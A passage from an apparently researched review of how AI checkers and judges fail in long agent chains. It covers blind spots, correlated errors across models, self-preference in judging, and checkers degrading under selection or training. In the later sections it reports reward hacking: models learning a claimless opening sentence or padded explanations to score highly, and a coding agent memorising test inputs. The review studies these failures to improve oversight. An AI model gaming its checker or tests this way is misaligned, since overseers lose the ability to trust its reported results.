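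Checking can lengthen the longest chain that has an even chance of success by a factor of at most about 1/s. With a 5% blind spot, that factor is 20, which takes the chain from 68 steps to roughly 1,400. For 99% success over 1,000 steps at this error rate, no more than one error in 1,000 may lie in the blind spot, and for a million steps, no more than one in a million.

A better generator helps only if the product εs falls. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports that one fixed checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. These are average false-accept rates, which are different from the blind spot, the share of errors that always pass. If the blind spot grew in the same proportion, the larger model would have to make about 4.6 times fewer errors to keep the limit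 where it was.

The formula assumes that blind-spot errors are spread evenly over tasks. If half the tasks had none and the other half had twice the average, about 68% of chains could succeed instead of 60%.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, give an example of the same ceiling from cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so k rounds should reduce false accepts to 4^(−k). But a stray memory error can flip one bit of the program and make it accept everything. If p is the probability that this has happened, the false-accept rate is

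4^(−k)(1 − p) + p

Gunn and colleagues estimate p at about 2.6 × 10^(−13) for a program that has been in ordinary memory for a month. Sixty-four rounds of the test should give a false-accept rate of about 3 × 10^(−39), but no number of rounds can push the rate below p, because if the program is damaged, every round runs on the same damaged program. The remedy is error-correcting memory.

Voting has a floor of its own. Li and Hai model each judge's verdict as depending on a hidden score, part of which all judges share. If each judge is right with probability p (above one half) and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

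Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For judges who are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, that is about 12%. A single judge is wrong 20% of the time, so unlimited votes remove less than half of the errors.

### When an extra gate does harm

So far no gate has rejected a right answer. If the true-accept rate β also varies, from one right answer to another, then

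odds after k gates = odds before × E[β^k] / E[α^k]

When the checker shares the generator's mistakes, repeated checks can reject correct answers and keep wrong ones. An unusual but correct answer might pass each check only half the time, so it would rarely pass ten in a row, while an error the checker can't recognize keeps passing.

In Han's example, β averages 67%, and the errors are the same as before, with an average α of 30%. At the first gate, right answers are more than twice as likely to pass as wrong ones. At the sixth, 76% of the remaining right answers pass and 78% of the remaining wrong ones do, so the gate slightly raises the share of wrong answers.

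| Gates | Reliability if gates were independent | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 75.1% |
| 20 | about 100% | 62.3% |

The rule for independent gates, that a gate helps whenever β is higher than α, therefore guarantees only that the first gate helps. The effect of many gates depends on whether answers that are almost always accepted are more common among the right answers or the wrong ones. With these gates, a 1,000-step chain with a 1% error rate would succeed at most about 7% of the time.

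When a system regenerates rejected answers, every retry is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the checker. Han overlooks this in suggesting that false alarms only add time. If each attempt is an independent draw, retries don't change the ratio of right to wrong answers among those that pass. False alarms can therefore do harm in the retry schemes that agents commonly use.

Gunn and colleagues found the same reversal in a model of police line-ups. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but one line-up in 100 is biased, so that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then falls towards 50%. Witnesses in an unbiased line-up fail to recognise a guilty suspect so often that a long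 run of agreement suggests bias. Similarly, if a checker normally rejects a third of good work, ten acceptances of the same step in a row are a reason to look at it more closely.

### Checkers with different blind spots

Since repeating one checker has a limit, the obvious alternative is to add a different one. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, and for methods A and B

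P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the two fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative value for a real system. They expect it to be positive, though usually smaller than for two programs built the same way.

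For gates, the limit depends on how much the blind spots overlap. Suppose two checkers each have a blind spot covering 5% of errors, and the system can run both any number of times. If they miss the same errors, the 1,000-step chain is still limited to 60%. If the blind spots overlap only by chance, the shared part is 0.25% of errors and the limit rises to about 98%, while with no overlap the limit disappears.

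Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide a fixed number of versions among the available methods. When the system fails only if every version fails, and the methods are otherwise equally good, the most even split is best. A wrong step gets through only if every gate passes it, so five gates drawn from three equally good kinds of checker should be split two, two and one.

A different checker can still be a bad choice. Littlewood and colleagues point out that if method B is much less reliable than method A, two programs built with A may fail together less often than one built with A and one built with B, however much the two methods' failures differ. Han's equations don't resolve such trade-offs because they use a single α for each error across all gates. With different checkers, each error needs a separate α for each checker.

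### Two verdicts show the correlation but not the ceiling

Estimating the correlation is fairly easy. Han's method starts with a collection of the generator's own wrong answers and asks the checker about each one twice. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong answers, the checker accepts 30% of them on a typical pass, and 153 pass both times. Independent verdicts would have passed 90 twice. The estimate is

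ρ = (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.30

Planted errors, or errors from another model, can't substitute for the generator's own, because their distribution of α may be quite different. Han writes that the method needs only records of acceptances and rejections, but someone must first determine which answers are wrong.

A high correlation is a reason to stop adding copies of the same gate, but it doesn't show how much more copies could improve the result. In the chain table above, the two correlated checkers have the same average α and the same correlation, and they perform identically with one gate or two. No analysis of two verdicts per error could tell them apart, yet one can't get past 60% and the other reaches 98.9% with 100 gates.

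Collecting more verdicts per error helps only slowly, because with R verdicts a tester can't reliably distinguish an error that always passes from one that fails about once in R attempts. Han simulated two checkers for a generator that is right half the time. One accepted a tenth of the errors every time, which caps reliability at 91%. The other accepted the same tenth 97% of the time, so enough gates could in principle push reliability towards 100%. The results looked almost the same after five verdicts per error but were clearly different after 50.

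A developer who plans to use five gates can directly measure how many errors get past all five, without knowing the ceiling. But showing with 95% confidence that no more than one error in 1,000 survives takes about 3,000 known errors, all of them caught. A generator with a 1% error rate makes that many in about 300,000 steps, and someone has to find them without relying on the checker under test.

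Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that, for three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail at once. In a test of 67 models on competition mathematics, all of them got 17 of 330 problems wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the excess because they would make every model look wrong together, but the proof doesn't depend on this data.

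A running system's own records don't reveal these errors either, because an error the checker can't detect is recorded as a pass, just like a correct answer. Rajput and colleagues had a small model answer school mathematics problems while a second model checked its work, and a stronger answer replaced each rejected one. They used the known answers only to measure the true error rate. According to the checker, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong throughout the experiment, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%.

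Han's theory has passed only synthetic tests. In the main test, Han generated verdicts on 4,000 simulated errors, fitted the model to eight verdicts per error, and predicted a reliability of 95.4% after five gates. The true value was 95.3%, while the formula that assumes independence gave 99.8%. But the simulated values of α came from the same beta family that the fitted model assumes, so the test shows only that the estimation works when the theory is true. Whether real checkers' errors follow such a curve has not yet been measured. The inequality between E[α^k] and (E[α])^k holds for any curve, as does the ceiling if a blind spot exists.

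## How often do models make the same mistakes?

Software engineers tested programs for shared mistakes long before anyone could test language models for them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification without cooperating. Each program read a set of simulated radar points and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

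Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Algirdas Avižienis and colleagues at UCLA, who had pioneered N-version programming, objected that a more disciplined development process would have prevented most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never called the method useless. In a study with Susan Brilliant that same year, they traced the failures to individual faults and concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would have made little difference. Some programs contained unrelated mistakes but failed on the same inputs, because unusual inputs can expose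 several kinds of mistake.

Research on models is ambiguous in the same way. A checker may miss an error because it has learned the same falsehood as the generator, or because the case is hard for any checker. The wrong step gets through either way, but switching to another model may help only if that model doesn't share the problem.

### A model checking its own work

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model corrects an error more readily when someone else seems to have made it. In one condition, the error stood in the model's own answer and the model continued from there. In the other, the identical error stood in the user's message. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer:

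gap = 1 − (success when the error is its own) / (success when the error is the user's)

On average, 14 open models that don't reason before answering were 64.5% less likely to recover from an error in their own answer than from the same error in the user's message. At that rate, a model that recovered from 60 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from only about 21 of them in its own answer. Tsui calls this gap a "blind spot", but the figure compares two success rates and doesn't show that there are errors a checker always accepts.

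Tsui inserted these errors, although Han describes them as self-generated. Some came from simple rules, some from GPT-4.1 and some from existing solutions by language models. The results for real errors are much less striking. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

The larger gap seems to come mainly from models not starting to check their work unless prompted. They weren't asked to check their own answers, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning data contains few examples of a writer correcting a mistake. Training one model on 5,306 answers that did contain corrections reduced its gap by 76%, and models trained to reason before answering had little or no gap. A separate gate avoids much of this problem because it explicitly prompts a model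 for a verdict.

Checking answers in a fresh context doesn't avoid shared errors. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality lies. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, judging every answer in a fresh context with no sign of which model had written it. The models accepted roughly seven in ten of their own wrong answers.

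Some models accept more answers than others, and some write more convincing errors. Jin and colleagues controlled for both differences statistically and estimated that a judge's odds of accepting an error were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, depending on the model, when the judge had made the error itself. At these ratios, a model that accepts half of another model's comparable errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

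A model makes errors on questions that are hard for that particular model, and the same weakness may make those errors hard for it to spot. So this need not mean that models favor their own answers. When the researchers hid the wrong answer and asked the model to solve the question again, it repeated the error, or gave a compatible answer, 79% of the time. Deference to the earlier answer is unlikely to explain this, because the model couldn't see it.

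The size of the effect may differ for other models and tasks. The six models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and in a separate comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on ordinary ones.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Two accurate models often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) removes this effect by counting only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the larger one, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

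More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more, while two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed 13 or 14 points more. On the larger leaderboard, sharing both a company and a base architecture added about 14 points, and the same increase in accuracy added about 5.

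Different names don't guarantee different models, either. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors become more alike as models improve. They corrected for accuracy in another way:

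similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. If each is right 90% of the time, both would be right 81% of the time, so chance agreement is at least 81%. One study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy.

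Similar mistakes can also bias a model that checks another model's work. In the same study, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, a score of 71% and Llama-3.1-70B a score of 67%, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

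Mistakes in the answer keys could cause part of the rise with accuracy. Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, and good models give the true answer to those questions. These questions would make up under a tenth of the apparent errors for a model that scores 60%, but nearly a third for one that scores 90%. Two excellent models would then seem to share many errors on questions that both got right. Neither way of correcting for accuracy removes this effect.

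### How much of it is shared difficulty?

Correcting for accuracy also doesn't remove the effect of question difficulty. Suppose a test has only yes-or-no questions. Two models always get the easy half right, and each gets the hard half right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Both are 80% accurate, so their expected chance agreement is 68%. They actually agree on 76% of the questions, which gives a similarity of 0.25, only because the same questions are hard for both. Likewise, a question with one tempting wrong option would raise agreement on Kim and colleagues' measure, even between models that have nothing else in common.

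Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, and concluded that difficulty was not a major reason why similarity rises with accuracy. That seems reasonable, but we can't tell from it how much of the similarity at a given level of accuracy comes from difficulty.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to control for difficulty directly. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs also had labels from 100 people. Kohli treated the majority label as correct and used the amount of disagreement to measure difficulty. Kohli then simulated judges that had the models' error rates at each of three difficulty levels but erred independently within each level.

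The majority vote was right about 94% of the time with the simulated judges but 72% of the time with the real ones, almost the same as the best single judge. Kohli attributes only 7% of this gap to the difficulty of the pairs, or 13.5% when the pairs are divided into ten difficulty levels instead of three. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The headline figure of two votes comes from a standard formula in survey statistics. If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, then n judges are worth

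n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent ones. With a φ of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. This φ includes the effect of difficulty, which Kohli removes only in the simulation.

Disagreement among people is also an imperfect measure of how difficult an item is for models. If every model mislabels a sentence pair but few people do, Kohli's method treats the pair as easy and counts the shared errors as dependence. A comparison with people in the same paper suggests that difficulty alone can make extra votes much less valuable. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item at random, so the simulated people were independent on any given item. They were still worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes in the three datasets, and differences between items caused the whole loss. The models were worth even fewer votes, so the difficulty that people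 notice probably doesn't fully explain the models' shared errors.

Chen tested 67 models on competition mathematics but did not try to separate shared misconceptions from problems that were too hard for every model. Chen did show that a question's format can hide joint failure. For each multiple-choice science question, at least one model chose the right option. When Chen posed 79 of these questions without the options, there were 10 that no model answered correctly.

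Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss the same question only about once in three million questions. An agent rarely chooses from a list, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often a whole group of checkers would fail together. Chen tested 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, which also had no options to choose from, and all 18 failed the same five.

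Chen also warns against confusing two kinds of correlation. Researchers can correlate the models' right-or-wrong results directly, or estimate a *latent correlation* between hidden scores assumed to lie behind those results. For the mathematics problems, the direct correlation was 0.53 and the latent one 0.78. A statistical model that needs the latent correlation underestimated joint failure by a factor of 32 when given the direct one, and by a factor of 2.5 when given the correct input. Correlations from different studies are therefore comparable only if they are of the same kind.

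A checker can also miss an error that it would never make. Rajput and colleagues' checker missed errors more often when the generator was stronger, which they attribute to the errors being subtler. Subtler errors would mislead any checker of that ability, whether or not it shared the generator's misconceptions. A high false-accept rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence of correlated errors.

### Repeating, rephrasing and changing families

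Asking the same model again adds almost nothing. When Li and Hai sampled the same model several times, the median latent correlation between its verdicts was 1.00. Changing the prompt or the sampling settings hardly helped either. Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.17 independent votes with a reworded prompt, 2.15 with the labels in reverse order, and 2.17 with more randomness in sampling. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94, perhaps because the reasoning led the models to the same errors.

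Using a different model family helps more, though by varying amounts. The table shows direct correlations between models' errors. The last column gives 1/φ, the upper limit on how many independent judges a panel with that correlation could be equivalent to, however large the panel.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families | Most independent votes from different families |
|---|---|---|---|
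| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.6 |

In each of the three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two judges came from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's worth to 1.93 votes, partly because the panel then had two fewer judges. The best judges also tended to fail on the same items.

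Other studies found a bigger difference. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they clearly beat each individual judge, which Kohli's panel did not. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes. Two of its judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. However, after adjusting for the models' abilities, Li and Hai could not establish that family had a separate effect on wrongly approved items.

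A different model is less useful if it is less accurate. Chen found that mixing three models usually gave worse answers than using the best of the three alone, because the weaker models outvoted it. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points on one benchmark.

Rajput and colleagues' measurements on real models also suggest that a checker's strength can matter more than its family. They used OpenAI models to check answers from Alibaba's Qwen models. One checker, GPT-4o-mini, still accepted 42% of a generator's wrong answers to hard mathematics problems, while GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the right ones. Its β/α was therefore about 17, compared with 9.5 for the checker in the earlier examples.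 But there were only about 78 wrong answers, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to over 40.

Rajput and colleagues treat the extra rejections as a serious drawback because their system sends each rejected answer to an expensive model. In a long chain where one missed error can ruin the result, catching more errors may be well worth the extra rejections.

### Fresh context and narrower questions

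Having a model check its own work in a new context, without telling it who wrote the work, removes some causes of error but doesn't make the check independent. In Sion and April's software experiment, the same model caught more faults when it wrote tests in a new context, but those faults had been planted. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, the models had made the errors themselves, and all six still favoured their own errors even without the earlier conversation or the author's name.

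Jin and colleagues then changed the checker's task. In their MirageCheck method, the model first answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If the two answers differ, the model writes a neutral question about the visual detail that separates them. In a fresh context, it examines the image and answers only that question. It then decides which of the two answers the observation supports, without knowing which was the original.

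For instance, if a lesion is on the left in the original answer and on the right in the new one, the model would be asked only where the lesion is. The new answer determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote against the original. The table gives averages over six models and five datasets, with β calculated from the reported accuracy.

| How the model checks an answer | Wrong answers accepted (α) | Right answers accepted (β) | β/α |
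|---|---|---|---|
| Judges it directly | 73% | 84% | 1.2 |
| Solves the question again and compares | 90% | 95% | 1.1 |
| Describes the relevant evidence, then judges | 59% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Uses MirageCheck | 40% | 62% | 1.6 |

MirageCheck gives the best ratio, but it still accepts two in five wrong answers and rejects more than a third of right ones. On one of the five datasets, it was slightly worse than direct judgement at telling right answers from wrong ones. Solving the question again was the worst of the four checks because the model usually made the same mistake twice.

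Specialised small checkers might avoid some shared errors because they learn from different examples and answer a narrower question, but the evidence is thin. The small checker in Dastidar's spreadsheet system and Rahman and colleagues' Scout both did better than larger models. But neither experiment measured whether the small checker's misses overlapped less with the generator's errors, so its advantage may have come only from better training for the task.

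### Giving several checkers a veto

We can use Li and Hai's data to roughly estimate how many errors several real models would stop if any one of them could reject a step. They collected 174,384 verdicts from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. On bad items, the average latent correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6.

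Suppose each checker accepts 25% of wrong steps and every pair has that correlation. Li and Hai's simplest model then gives these results:

| Checkers that must all accept | Wrong steps accepted if independent | Wrong steps accepted at a latent correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 5% |

A second checker still catches almost half of the errors that the first one misses. Going from three checkers to five catches only about 40% of the remaining errors, and each extra checker increases the chance of a false alarm. Many of the bad items contained planted faults, so the correlation could be different for errors that a generator makes itself. The calculation also relies on pairwise correlations, which Chen proved don't determine how often a whole group fails together.

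Rajput and colleagues tested a veto only in a simulation. Their artificial checker approved everything in a randomly chosen region covering 70% of possible inputs and judged well elsewhere. It accepted 76% of wrong answers. With four such checkers, each with its own independently chosen region, 40% of wrong answers got past all four. After the system had also trained on its corrections, the rate of wrong answers delivered to users was 25% with one checker and 14% with four. The gain depends on the regions being independent. The simulation assumes this, but the studies of real models give little reason to expect it.

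## Does a checker stay accurate when outputs are selected or trained to pass it?

A generator and a checker can share mistakes before they are paired, and using the checker can create more. A false-accept rate α measured on ordinary outputs is an average over the errors the generator happens to make. If a system keeps the outputs that pass, or trains the generator to produce more like them, the remaining errors are increasingly ones the checker misses.

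The effect on the checker's accuracy depends on how strongly the system optimizes outputs to pass. It might sample until an output passes, take the highest-scored of many samples, or train the generator on the checker's verdicts. Choosing among k samples can make any given output at most k times as likely, while training has no such limit. For example, if the generator makes an error once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 100 samples returns that error at most once in 10,000 selections.

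### Sampling until something passes

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early warning about retrying until a test passes. They had models write at least 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, then ran the programs that passed its tests on a much larger set of hidden tests. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program returned them but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

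Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Some models' passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy even with unlimited retries.

The share of passes that were false also grew with the number of attempts allowed. Retries don't change that share for any single problem. But easy problems pass early and drop out, so the later attempts go to problems like the earlier hard step, where most passes are false. Suppose 80 of 100 problems are easy and 20 are hard. Attempts are right 90% of the time on the easy problems and 1% of the time on the hard ones, and the tests accept every right answer and 10% of wrong ones.

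| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2 | 2.8 | 3.7% | 69.4 |
| 2 | 78.9 | 4.6 | 5.5% | 74.2 |
| 5 | 79.9 | 8.8 | 10% | 71.1 |
| Unlimited | 81.0 | 19.0 | 19% | 61.9 |

The tests are equally accurate in every row, with an α of 10%, and only the mix of problems changes. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, two attempts are best. When Stroebl and colleagues set the harm of a wrong answer at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. When the harm was high enough, it was better not to try at all. These models are now old, and the share of false passes rose much faster for some than for others.

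Coding agents apply more pressure than this because they see which tests fail and revise their programs accordingly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. Nearly all the agents' programs passed the visible tests. The worst gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. More rounds of revision did not reliably shrink the gap. The paper counts the whole gap as exploitation of the tests, which seems too broad. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs, but in other programs the features worked separately and failed together, which could be due to ordinary bugs. In either case, the visible pass rate was a poor guide to whether the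 program worked.

### Choosing the highest score

Picking the best-scored sample introduces a different problem, which Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse with a simple model. The generator makes k numerical guesses, and a judge scores each by how close it is to what the judge takes to be the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 100, the guesses average 90 with a standard deviation of 10, and the judge gives its top score to 115. If the system always takes the highest-scored guess, their model gives these errors:

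| Number of guesses | Typical error of the chosen guess (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 |

Suppose the true answer is 100 and the judge scores a guess of 115 highest. The judge helps at first, because a guess of 100 is closer than a guess of 90 to both numbers. With many guesses, some land near 115 and the system picks those. If the judge scored 103 highest instead, the error would settle near 3 and a large number of guesses would do no harm.

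The best number of guesses therefore depends on how much closer to or farther from the truth the judge's ideal is than the generator's usual answers. It also depends on how strictly the system follows the scores. A softer rule makes high-scored guesses more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. In this example, with unlimited guesses, the best such rule would cut the typical error from 15 to 7.5. Finding that rule, or the best number of guesses, requires some cases with known answers.

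Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern when one small language model solved school mathematics problems and another judged the solutions. Accuracy peaked at a limited number of samples. When the judge was instead a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, errors fell almost steadily as the number of samples grew. That judge was nearly ideal for choosing among ordinary solutions to these problems.

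### Training on the checker's verdicts

The same checker failed completely as a training signal. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a problem and training makes the higher-scored ones more likely. Process reward models supplied the only reward. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a stock opening sentence that made no mathematical claim, so the checker, which looks for wrong steps, had nothing to penalise.

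With a different process reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the reward gain disappeared, which means that part came from style. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so exploiting the checker may have been the only way it could improve its score. But a better model can face the same situation at a hard step in a long chain.

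Other experiments found similar failures. In *ScalePRM* (2025), some ways of rewarding steps led models to keep adding steps, while another led to single-step solutions. Failures can also appear late in training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from one trained checker matched a stronger model's judgement for about 450 rounds before the two diverged.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens with a fixed checker that accepts every right answer. Let p be the share of answers that pass and q the share of passing answers that are wrong, so that the model is right p(1 − q) of the time. Training always raises p in their idealised version, but accuracy falls whenever

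p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

In the simplest case, the model can give only one right answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, and training adjusts each separately. The equations imply that q grows only if it starts above one half, because training reinforces whichever passing answer is more common. Real models are less predictable, since learning one answer also changes the chances of others. In one simulation, accuracy rose throughout when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%.

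They also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The model first learned from examples of which 30% were right, 30% were wrong but accepted by the checker, and 40% were wrong and rejected, so α was 43%. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with the checker unchanged, 99.4% of answers passed but only 2.2% were right, which puts α at about 99%.

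### A training run with a known true score

In most such experiments, the "true" score comes from another imperfect checker. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, instead chose a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. In this task, a 4-billion-parameter model explained why an access policy had allowed or blocked an agent's request. Each request had ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the program could find every minimal set of features that settled a decision.

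The true score combined precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of a minimal set of deciding features that the explanation cited. One flawed checker rewarded only sufficiency, the extent to which the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three settled the decision, which gives a true score of about 0.55.

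After 150 training steps, the flawed checker gave the model's explanations an average score of 0.940 on policies not used in training. Their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667, and a second run ended at 0.639. Two runs trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905. The padded explanations were no longer than the earlier ones, so a length limit would not have caught the problem.

Not every flawed checker did this kind of damage. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues compared pairs of explanations and counted how often each checker gave the worse one the higher score, with ties counting as half. The rate was 21% for the sufficiency checker and 9% for a language model used as a judge. The judge also slightly underrated explanations on average. Training on the judge's scores gave a true score of 0.865, about as good as training on the exact score. Training compares answers to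 the same question, so a checker that scores everything too low but ranks answers correctly does little harm. Random errors at a rate of 5% per feature also did little damage, but at 15% the true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs.

The direction of these results is more certain than their size. In ten further runs with different software, models and settings, the sufficiency checker always did worse than the exact score, though in three the difference was within the margin of error. The loss was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested showed why the loss was smaller.

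### Retraining the checker and holding checks back

One remedy is to keep retraining the checker as the generator changes. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mathematics with a checker that could see the reference answers. With a fixed checker, the model's average accuracy over five tests fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. When they updated the checker at every training step, accuracy rose to 58.0% instead.

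The updates relied on an external, hand-written rule to pick out answers that were almost certainly right. Another model then turned those answers into wrong ones for comparison. In a separate test, the rule accepted 63% of right answers and only 2.7% of wrong ones, for a β/α of 23. Training on the rule alone reached 57.5%, so retraining the checker prevented a collapse but added little beyond what the rule achieved. Many steps in office work have neither a reference answer nor such a rule.

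*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a way to label harder proofs without humans. The method alternates between improving a proof checker and using it to train the generator, with extra checking to label proofs that are difficult to judge. The resulting model did well on competition mathematics. But joint training can also create new failures. *V₁* (2026) warns that if the checker is rewarded for judging pairs of wrong answers, the generator may drift towards empty answers, which are easy to reject correctly.

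A held-out check can reveal errors that the checker accepted. Moya and colleagues prove that these errors can't be detected from the checker's own training record. In their digit task, they audited accepted answers against the true labels and used the results to push training away from errors. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. These audits were always correct, whereas human reviewers would make some mistakes.

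A held-out check stops being independent if developers keep retraining the model until it passes, because this selects for passing just as repeated sampling does. Sion and April recommend hiding the tests from the builder and returning only an example of each failure. These examples still give the builder some information about the tests, so a check used many times needs fresh cases.

Making the checker stronger also helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong checker's scores stayed close to those of a reference panel throughout training. The panel still disagreed on 15% to 28% of the criteria that the checker newly marked as met, but this share did not grow.

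Proof kernels remove most of the problem, because neither repeated sampling nor training can fill the set of accepted proofs with false ones. The remaining weakness is the formal statement being proved. If the generator also writes it, training may favour statements that are easier to prove than the intended one, so someone outside the training loop has to set or review the statement.

### What this does to a chain

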